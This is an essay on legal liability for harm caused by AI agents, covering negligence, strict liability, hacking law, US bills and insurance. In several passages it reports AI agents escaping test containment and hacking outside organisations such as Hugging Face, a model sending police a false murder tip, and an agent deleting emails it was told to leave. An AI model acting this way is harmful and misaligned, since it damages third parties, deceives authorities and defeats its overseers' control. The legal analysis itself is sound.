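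After release, by contrast, a developer can face product liability claims. Tech Observer reports that California courts have grouped several such claims over ChatGPT, which OpenAI supplies to the public. In many American states, strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes, can also bring these claims, but they mostly cover physical injury and property damage.

Oddly, a developer may therefore be strictly liable for a finished model with all its safeguards, but liable only for carelessness while testing a more dangerous version without them. Product liability developed for goods that leave the factory, and a factory's neighbours could sue on other grounds. But a model that can reach the internet from a test environment can harm people anywhere before it goes on sale.

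### Intent and the hacking laws

A person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a federal crime. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Intent was also the difficulty in Alice's case. Victims can sue under the Act for larger losses, but they must also prove intent. The Act also rules out civil claims under it for negligently designed software, which is close to what Hugging Face would be alleging.

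California's law is easier to satisfy because it requires knowledge rather than intent. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under the US Supreme Court's definition, people are wilfully blind if they believe something is very probably true and deliberately avoid finding out. An engineer who suspected that the agents were attacking outsiders and chose not to check the logs might meet this definition, but one who forgot to check would only have been careless.

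LASST also cites the agents' written reasoning, in which one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". The description was accurate, but unless someone at OpenAI read it at the time, it doesn't show that any person knew about the plan.

A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times and keeps testing can be almost certain that more will escape, without knowing which ones or whom they will attack. The law usually doesn't treat this kind of knowledge as intent. A firm that builds skyscrapers knows that some of its workers will probably get hurt over the years, but it doesn't injure them intentionally. The developer's knowledge matters in negligence, because it should have led the developer to take better precautions.

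### Could no one be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, citing Bloomberg). This poses a problem for the Trump administration, which prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build.

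Others think the existing law is adequate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, says in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption", though it was discussing chatbots and consumer protection. Bonta similarly says that companies must have proper safeguards when they build or test anything that can hurt people, whether it is "a car or a toy".

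Bonta's side has the better argument when a developer tests a system it knows to be risky. Negligence law has never required the defendant to intend the harm. Lack of intent doesn't excuse a demolition company that brings down a wall on its neighbour's shop, and it shouldn't excuse a developer that only wanted a test score.

But Weil's warning still holds in two situations. The developer may have taken reasonable care, in which case there is neither a crime nor negligence. Or it may have been careless, but the victim's loss is purely economic. A victim who can identify a human hacker has a much simpler case, because the hacker meant to break in. If an agent carries out the same break-in, the victim has to examine the developer's safety practices and persuade a court that they were inadequate.

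### Incidents at other developers

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in early August that Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. A victim's lawyer would probably concentrate on the configuration mistake, because a court can assess it without deciding how a model reasons.

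CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The non-profits' complaint identifies the recipient as the Philadelphia Police Department and cites an ABC News report that the tip concerned an unsolved murder. This illustrates Weil's point. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime, but if nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, no person committed that crime. A negligence claim might not help the police either, because American courts often refuse to let public bodies recover the cost of their ordinary services. Someone the police wrongly questioned because of such a tip would have a more sympathetic case, but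 would still have to show a loss that the law compensates.

In October, after that disclosure, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but such a statement doesn't give victims a legal claim.

Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to the summary in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). The warning makes it harder for the company to claim later that it never considered the possibility of being liable. It isn't an admission that Anthropic owes anyone money, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders.

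### When a user is running the agent

A stranger's claim against the developer usually gets harder once the agent is in someone else's hands.

| | Developer tests its own agent | User runs a released agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task and the access | The developer | The user |
| Model's safeguards | Possibly removed for the test | Normally switched on |
| Alleged carelessness | Poor containment or monitoring | Releasing the model too early or with weak safeguards |
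| Strict product liability | Probably not | Possible for injury or property damage |
| Who else may be at fault | Perhaps the victim | The user, the vendor and perhaps the victim |

In Alice's case, an agent hacked a cloud provider to book her a class. The provider has no contract with the developer, but that alone wouldn't defeat a negligence claim. American manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people other than their direct customers since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. The provider would have to prove that a careful developer would have tested the model more thoroughly or trained it to refuse. The developer could point to thousands of hours of tests, the vendor's harness, and the access Alice gave the agent. In England, under the Legal Statement by Lavy and colleagues, the claim would depend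 largely on whether anyone could have foreseen this kind of act.

Suppose instead that Alice had told the agent to hack the provider. She would have the intent that the hacking laws require, and the agent would be her tool. The developer would argue that her crime, not its model, was the real cause of the harm. This argument is weaker if the developer knew that its safeguards often failed against such requests, because the safeguards are meant to block them.

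A developer that runs the model on its own servers also keeps some control after release, because it can cut off a user whose agent is attacking someone. If it received a credible complaint from the victim and did nothing for two days, it would be in nearly the same position as a developer that ignores an alarm during its own test. A developer that has published the model's weights for anyone to download can't cut anyone off, so a claim against it would have to rest almost entirely on the decision to publish.

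## Would strict liability or other new rules close the gaps?

If everyone behind Alice's agent took reasonable care, the cloud provider it hacked has no claim in negligence. A legislature could give the provider a claim by making the developer, the vendor or Alice strictly liable. Strict liability would decide who pays for the break-in, and would also affect how carefully companies test their agents and which ones they release.

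### How liability rules change behaviour

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes the care a court would require owes nothing, so it takes that care whenever this is cheaper than paying damages. But care rarely removes all the risk, and victims bear the cost of the remaining accidents. Under strict liability, the company pays for the accidents it causes, including those that care doesn't prevent. It therefore has a reason to take the same care, and it also has to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all.

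Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to strangers. Better testing and monitoring would cost $4 million a year and cut the chance to 4%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $4 million a year, a saving of $6 million. A developer that can afford to pay for the harm would therefore pay for the testing and monitoring under either negligence or strict liability.

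| | Developer spends on care | Developer expects to pay in damages | Victims expect to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $4m | $0 | $4m |
| Strict liability | $4m | $4m | $0 |

In this case strict liability only moves the remaining $4 million from the victims to the developer, without making the developer any more careful. But suppose the agents earn $6 million a year before these costs. Under negligence the developer makes $2 million and keeps selling them. Under strict liability it would lose $2 million, so it has to redesign or withdraw them. If customers value the agents at no more than the $6 million they pay, withdrawing them is the right result, since the agents cost society $8 million.

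Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the same problem for AI agents. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties, negligence law may not deal with the harm adequately.

The example also assumes that victims of a careless developer always win. If they won only 30% of the time, a developer that skipped the precautions would expect to pay $3 million, which is less than the precautions cost. Strict liability makes these cases easier to win, although the victim still has to prove whose agent caused the damage.

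### Developers that can't pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with defendants who have too little money to pay what they owe. Suppose the developer can lose only $30 million. Under strict liability, care reduces its expected payments from $3 million to $1.2 million. The $1.8 million saving is less than the care costs, so the developer skips the care. Negligence doesn't help here either, because the careless developer expects to pay only $3 million, which is also less than the care costs.

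Under strict liability, a developer with $50 million in assets saves $3 million by taking care, which isn't enough to cover the cost of that care. Under negligence, taking care removes its whole expected liability of $5 million, so it takes care. Strict liability can therefore make a company with limited assets less careful than negligence would, at least if courts judge care accurately. This is a problem for proposals that reserve strict liability for the largest disasters, because those are the ones a developer is least able to pay for.

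Gaps in what the law compensates have a similar effect. If $70 million of the $100 million were pure economic loss that no court would compensate, even the richest developer would stand to lose only $30 million, the same as the developer with $30 million.

### Weil's proposals

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for near misses.

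Weil would use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, because no court can collect compensation for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills most of the people who might sue. The developer would pay for the risk of such a catastrophe earlier, when a similar failure causes harm it can afford to compensate.

Suppose an agent's failure causes $10 million of damage, and one such failure in 1,000 would have caused $50 billion, more than the developer could ever pay. The expected uncollectable harm is $50 million per failure, so the court would add $50 million to the $10 million. The developer would then have a strong reason to prevent such failures.

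The one-in-1,000 chance is hard to estimate, and the extra payment depends on it. If the true figure were one in 100, the payment would be $500 million, and if it were one in 100,000, it would be $500,000. No one can tell from records of past failures how often such failures would end in a catastrophe that has never happened. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Courts might uphold an award of $50 million in this example, but probably not one of $500 million.

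### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has drafted a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months.

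Victims would not have to prove a defect, which the Institute argues is impossible when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult if, for example, it had helped someone make a weapon. As under California's AB 316, developers could not argue that the AI acted on its own. Users, vendors and hosting companies would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its liability.

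The thresholds exclude almost all the harm agents are known to have caused so far. The damage to Yue's inbox and PocketOS's database falls far below them, and the attack on Hugging Face probably does too. The summary of the bill doesn't mention compulsory insurance, although a harm large enough to meet the thresholds could easily exceed a developer's assets.

Others would apply strict liability to smaller harms. Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that developers and deployers should be strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that the companies seeking vast revenues from AI should bear its risks instead of society.

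For everyday damage, meeting the fairness argument would cost fairly little. The vendor with 100,000 customers should expect about 2,000 wrong deletions a year. If each costs someone £2,000, the total is £4 million a year, or £40 per customer. A strictly liable vendor could add this to its price, so the customers who benefit from the agent would pay for the damage instead of people like Tomas.

### The case against strict liability

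Strict liability may drive useful products off the market. Suppose the agents in the earlier example, which earned $6 million and cost society $8 million, also saved users $10 million worth of time that the developer couldn't charge for. The agents would be worth $16 million, but a strictly liable developer would still withdraw them because it would owe more in damages than it earned. This worry is greatest for software that people give away.

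Politicians often put the same point in terms of competition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that, at the hearing where Ohm testified, Republican senators such as Joni Ernst stressed the danger of falling behind China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that a pending liability bill would set back American AI and the economy. Stricter liability would hold back some innovation, but accidents also cause losses, and negligence law leaves some of those losses with people who have no say in how much risk a developer takes.

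If strict liability made the developer pay for every wrong deletion, Maya would have less reason to limit her agent's access. A statute could let the developer recover part of the money from a careless user, but courts would then have to assess the user's care, which would bring back some of the disputes that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Liability rules are harder to apply to open-source developers, who can't cut off a dangerous user or charge a price that covers the risk. The Future of Life Institute's bill would still make them liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one involving somebody else's modified version. The bill's supporters can reply that a developer who can't recall a dangerous model should think harder before publishing it. That argument is persuasive for a model that could help cause mass deaths, but much less so for a volunteer's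 email assistant, which the bill doesn't cover.

Existing law may be good enough. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. He also doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that judges can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the victim may not need the car's data to prove fault. A court could draw the same inference about an agent that emptied a mailbox after being told to wait, though it might still not know whether the fault lay in the model or the harness.

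### The White House view

Treasury Secretary Bessent prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks agrees, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, and President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws may not be strong enough to deal with harm involving AI agents. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

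The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework, apparently the administration's, under which developers should not answer for third parties' misuse of their tools and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. This is in tension with using liability as a deterrent, which works only if a company can lose. Hugging Face's losses were probably economic, so a developer relying on the current rules might reasonably expect to pay little for them.

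In late September, AI executives signed a White House commitment on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". It may influence what courts consider reasonable care, but it doesn't give victims a claim.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several changes to these rules, but none of the bills appears to have passed either chamber as of early December 2026. Any that don't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

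| Proposal | Who pays | For what | What someone must prove | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | A failure to take reasonable safeguards, or reckless use | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm that AI causes to others | The harm and its cause, but not carelessness | Draft released 7 October 2026 |
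| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Injury, damage, distress and financial loss | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Introduced 29 September 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Companies that provide agents, as penalties | Breaking duties to the user | A breach of those duties | Introduced 21 July 2026; in committee |

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

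Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage. State attorneys general could bring cases, as could the federal government.

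The bill would largely solve the problem of intent. OpenAI was testing whether its model could hack, so it knew about this ability. The dispute would be about its safeguards. Alice would probably not be liable, because she did not know that her agent would break into anything.

The hacking law also defines loss broadly, including the cost of investigating an attack and restoring data, and revenue lost during an outage. If the bill keeps this definition, victims could recover much of what ordinary negligence law treats as pure economic loss. But the bill would not help Yue, whose agent deleted emails from an account it had permission to use. A developer with reasonable safeguards would also still owe nothing.

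The bill's status is slightly unclear. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but a day later LaCasse called it a planned bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

#### The CLAIM Act

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the four proposals, this one is closest to the strict liability in Shavell's comparison, and it could give Alice's cloud provider a claim against the developer. Whether it would help Tomas depends on whether its definition of harm includes purely financial loss.

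#### The AI LEAD Act

S. 2937, the bill by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). The bill's text (US Senate, *AI LEAD Act*) would give claimants four grounds, of which only the last is strict liability: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

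To win a design-defect claim, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would be fairly easy in some agent cases, where the alternative could be OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases or a harness that requires approval before each deletion. The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the incident itself when that kind of incident is ordinarily caused by a defect.

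The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so Tomas could claim his hotel costs. The bill would also prevent suppliers from unreasonably limiting their liability in standard terms, which could invalidate a cap like Cursor's. PocketOS might not benefit, because although the bill's headings mention harm to businesses, its list of who can sue names individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers, but not companies.

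The bill's rule for bankrupt developers is more questionable. If a court can't reach the developer or the developer can't pay, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the system, even for their own purposes. In the United States, Maya could therefore owe Tomas for a defect in a model whose developer had gone bankrupt, however careful she had been. She could then claim the money back from the developer, but it would be unable to repay her.

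The definition of a developer also makes no exception for free open-source software. The strict liability ground concerns the product's condition when it is sold or distributed, so it wouldn't cover a model that was still being tested, like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the bill's sponsors, argues that liability lets companies decide for themselves how to make their products safe. Senator Durbin, the lead sponsor, is retiring in January, so the bill will need a new lead sponsor if it lapses.

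#### Warner's duties to the user

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act instead borrows from the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put somebody else's interests before their own. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a "duty of loyalty" that an agent would owe its user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that providers would have to register with the FTC, follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek penalties.

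These duties would suit Yue's case well, since her agent did what she had told it not to do. The records would help anyone trying to reconstruct a failure. But the bill doesn't allocate losses between users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority, and its duties are owed to the user, so Tomas would gain very little. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* quotes Warner as saying that agents must be "accountable to the people they serve", which leaves out the people they harm.

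#### Other drafts

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Forkast describes a Stop Rogue AI Act that would tie liability to practical control, so a developer could not easily blame the user for a risk its own design made possible.

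A legislature could also reduce liability in exchange for better conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. An audit might prevent more harm than a lawsuit years later. But immunity would leave victims without compensation for any harm the audit failed to prevent, and a company would have little financial reason to do more than the auditors required.

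### Treating agents like dogs

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center use a framework taken from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. The city should correct the chatbot's mistakes and compensate people for them. A dangerous system under human control, such as one that prioritises emergency patients, is like a pit bull. It needs closer regulation, but the hospital or manufacturer is still liable.

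Foxes are low-risk systems with no particular owner, such as an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates them, though someone who released a malicious one could be liable. Wolves are dangerous systems with no accountable owner. Medieval communities killed wolves, and the equivalent for AI would be to find these systems and shut them down.

The framework is useful because it separates how hard a system is to control from whether it has an owner, two questions that arguments about "rogue AI" often combine. Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but those agents plainly belonged to OpenAI, which makes them more like escaped pit bulls. If a company stopped counting as an agent's owner once it lost control of it, the worst failures of containment would carry the least liability.

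Comparing AI agents to animals doesn't settle which liability rule to use, because English law has different rules for different animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a captive wolf is generally liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was, while liability for a dog depends much more on what the keeper knew. A legislature would still have to decide which AI agents should fall under the stricter rule.

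### The directive the EU withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the new Product Liability Directive, would have kept the requirement of fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

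The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive still gives consumers similar help with proof, but it doesn't cover businesses, so a European company in PocketOS's position has to rely on contracts and national law. The withdrawn directive might have helped that company against a careless supplier that withheld the relevant records, but would not have given it a claim against a careful one.

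### Insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of limited assets. Suppose the law required the developer with $30 million to carry $100 million of cover. Before adding its own costs, an insurer would charge about $10 million a year if the developer was careless and $4 million if it was careful. The developer would then pay for the $4 million of testing after all, because being careful would save it $6 million in premiums, and victims could collect in full.

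This only works if the insurer can check how careful the developer is. If it charged everyone $10 million, the developer would save nothing by taking care. An insurer would therefore want access to test results, incident logs and monitoring systems, and could refuse to cover a developer that kept them secret. The requirement would also force out developers that can't afford $8 million a year for care and insurance together. If their agents are this dangerous, forcing them out may be right, but it would favour the largest companies.

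Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability. Standard American general liability policies had long excluded most losses of electronic data. A separate cyber policy may cover them, but one written for attacks by outsiders may not pay when a company's own agent deletes a database using a valid password.

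Other insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched, offering both audits and insurance for agents. What triggers payment matters to buyers, because a policy against worse-than-expected performance may not pay when an agent wrongly deletes mail in one session out of 10,000, if its tests predicted that rate.

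Insurers are cautious partly because many AI failures can happen at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, so a company that insures a million drivers can predict its costs quite well. A faulty update to a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Nuclear power poses a similar problem, so American law requires each plant to buy insurance and all operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The law also caps what the industry has to pay, so the public bears part of the risk.

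Weil's proposal includes compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament also recommended in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI. The AI LEAD Act does not require insurance, even though its rule on insolvent developers shows that its sponsors knew developers might be unable to pay.

### Which rule addresses which gap

The accountability gaps have different causes, so a rule that closes one may have no effect on another.

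| Rule | Nobody was at fault | The victim can't prove the case | The law doesn't compensate the loss | The defendant can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General strict liability | Closes the gap | Helps, but the victim must prove the cause | No effect | No effect |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Closes it for catastrophes | Helps in catastrophes | Little effect | No effect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No effect | Removes the need to prove intent | May cover hacking losses | No effect |
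| CLAIM Act | Closes it for developers | Helps | Depends on its definition of harm | No effect |
| AI LEAD Act | Helps if there was a defect | Helps | Covers financial loss | Makes the deployer pay |
| AI AGENT Act | No effect | Requires useful records | No effect | No effect |
| Withdrawn EU directive | No effect | Would have helped | No effect | No effect |
| Compulsory insurance | No effect | No effect | No effect | Closes it up to the policy limit |

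Strict liability, the most discussed reform, would not by itself let Tomas recover the cost of his hotel. His loss is purely financial, so he first needs a rule that counts it as harm. Alice's cloud provider is more likely to benefit, because its main problem is that everyone was careful. The people whose identities were stolen after that break-in might need all four gaps closed.

Strict liability for every financial loss could produce an almost unlimited number of claims. A legislature could instead limit it to losses suffered by people whose data or accounts the agent directly affected, or cap the amount for each incident. The first limit could cover Tomas, because he wrote the message that the agent deleted, without covering everyone he later had to disappoint.

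Small claims also need to be worth bringing. The AI LEAD Act would let claimants seek their legal costs and sue as a group, which could matter more to Tomas than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Few lawyers would take a federal case over the cost of three weeks in a hotel, but some might take one for 2,000 people who lost messages because of the same fault.
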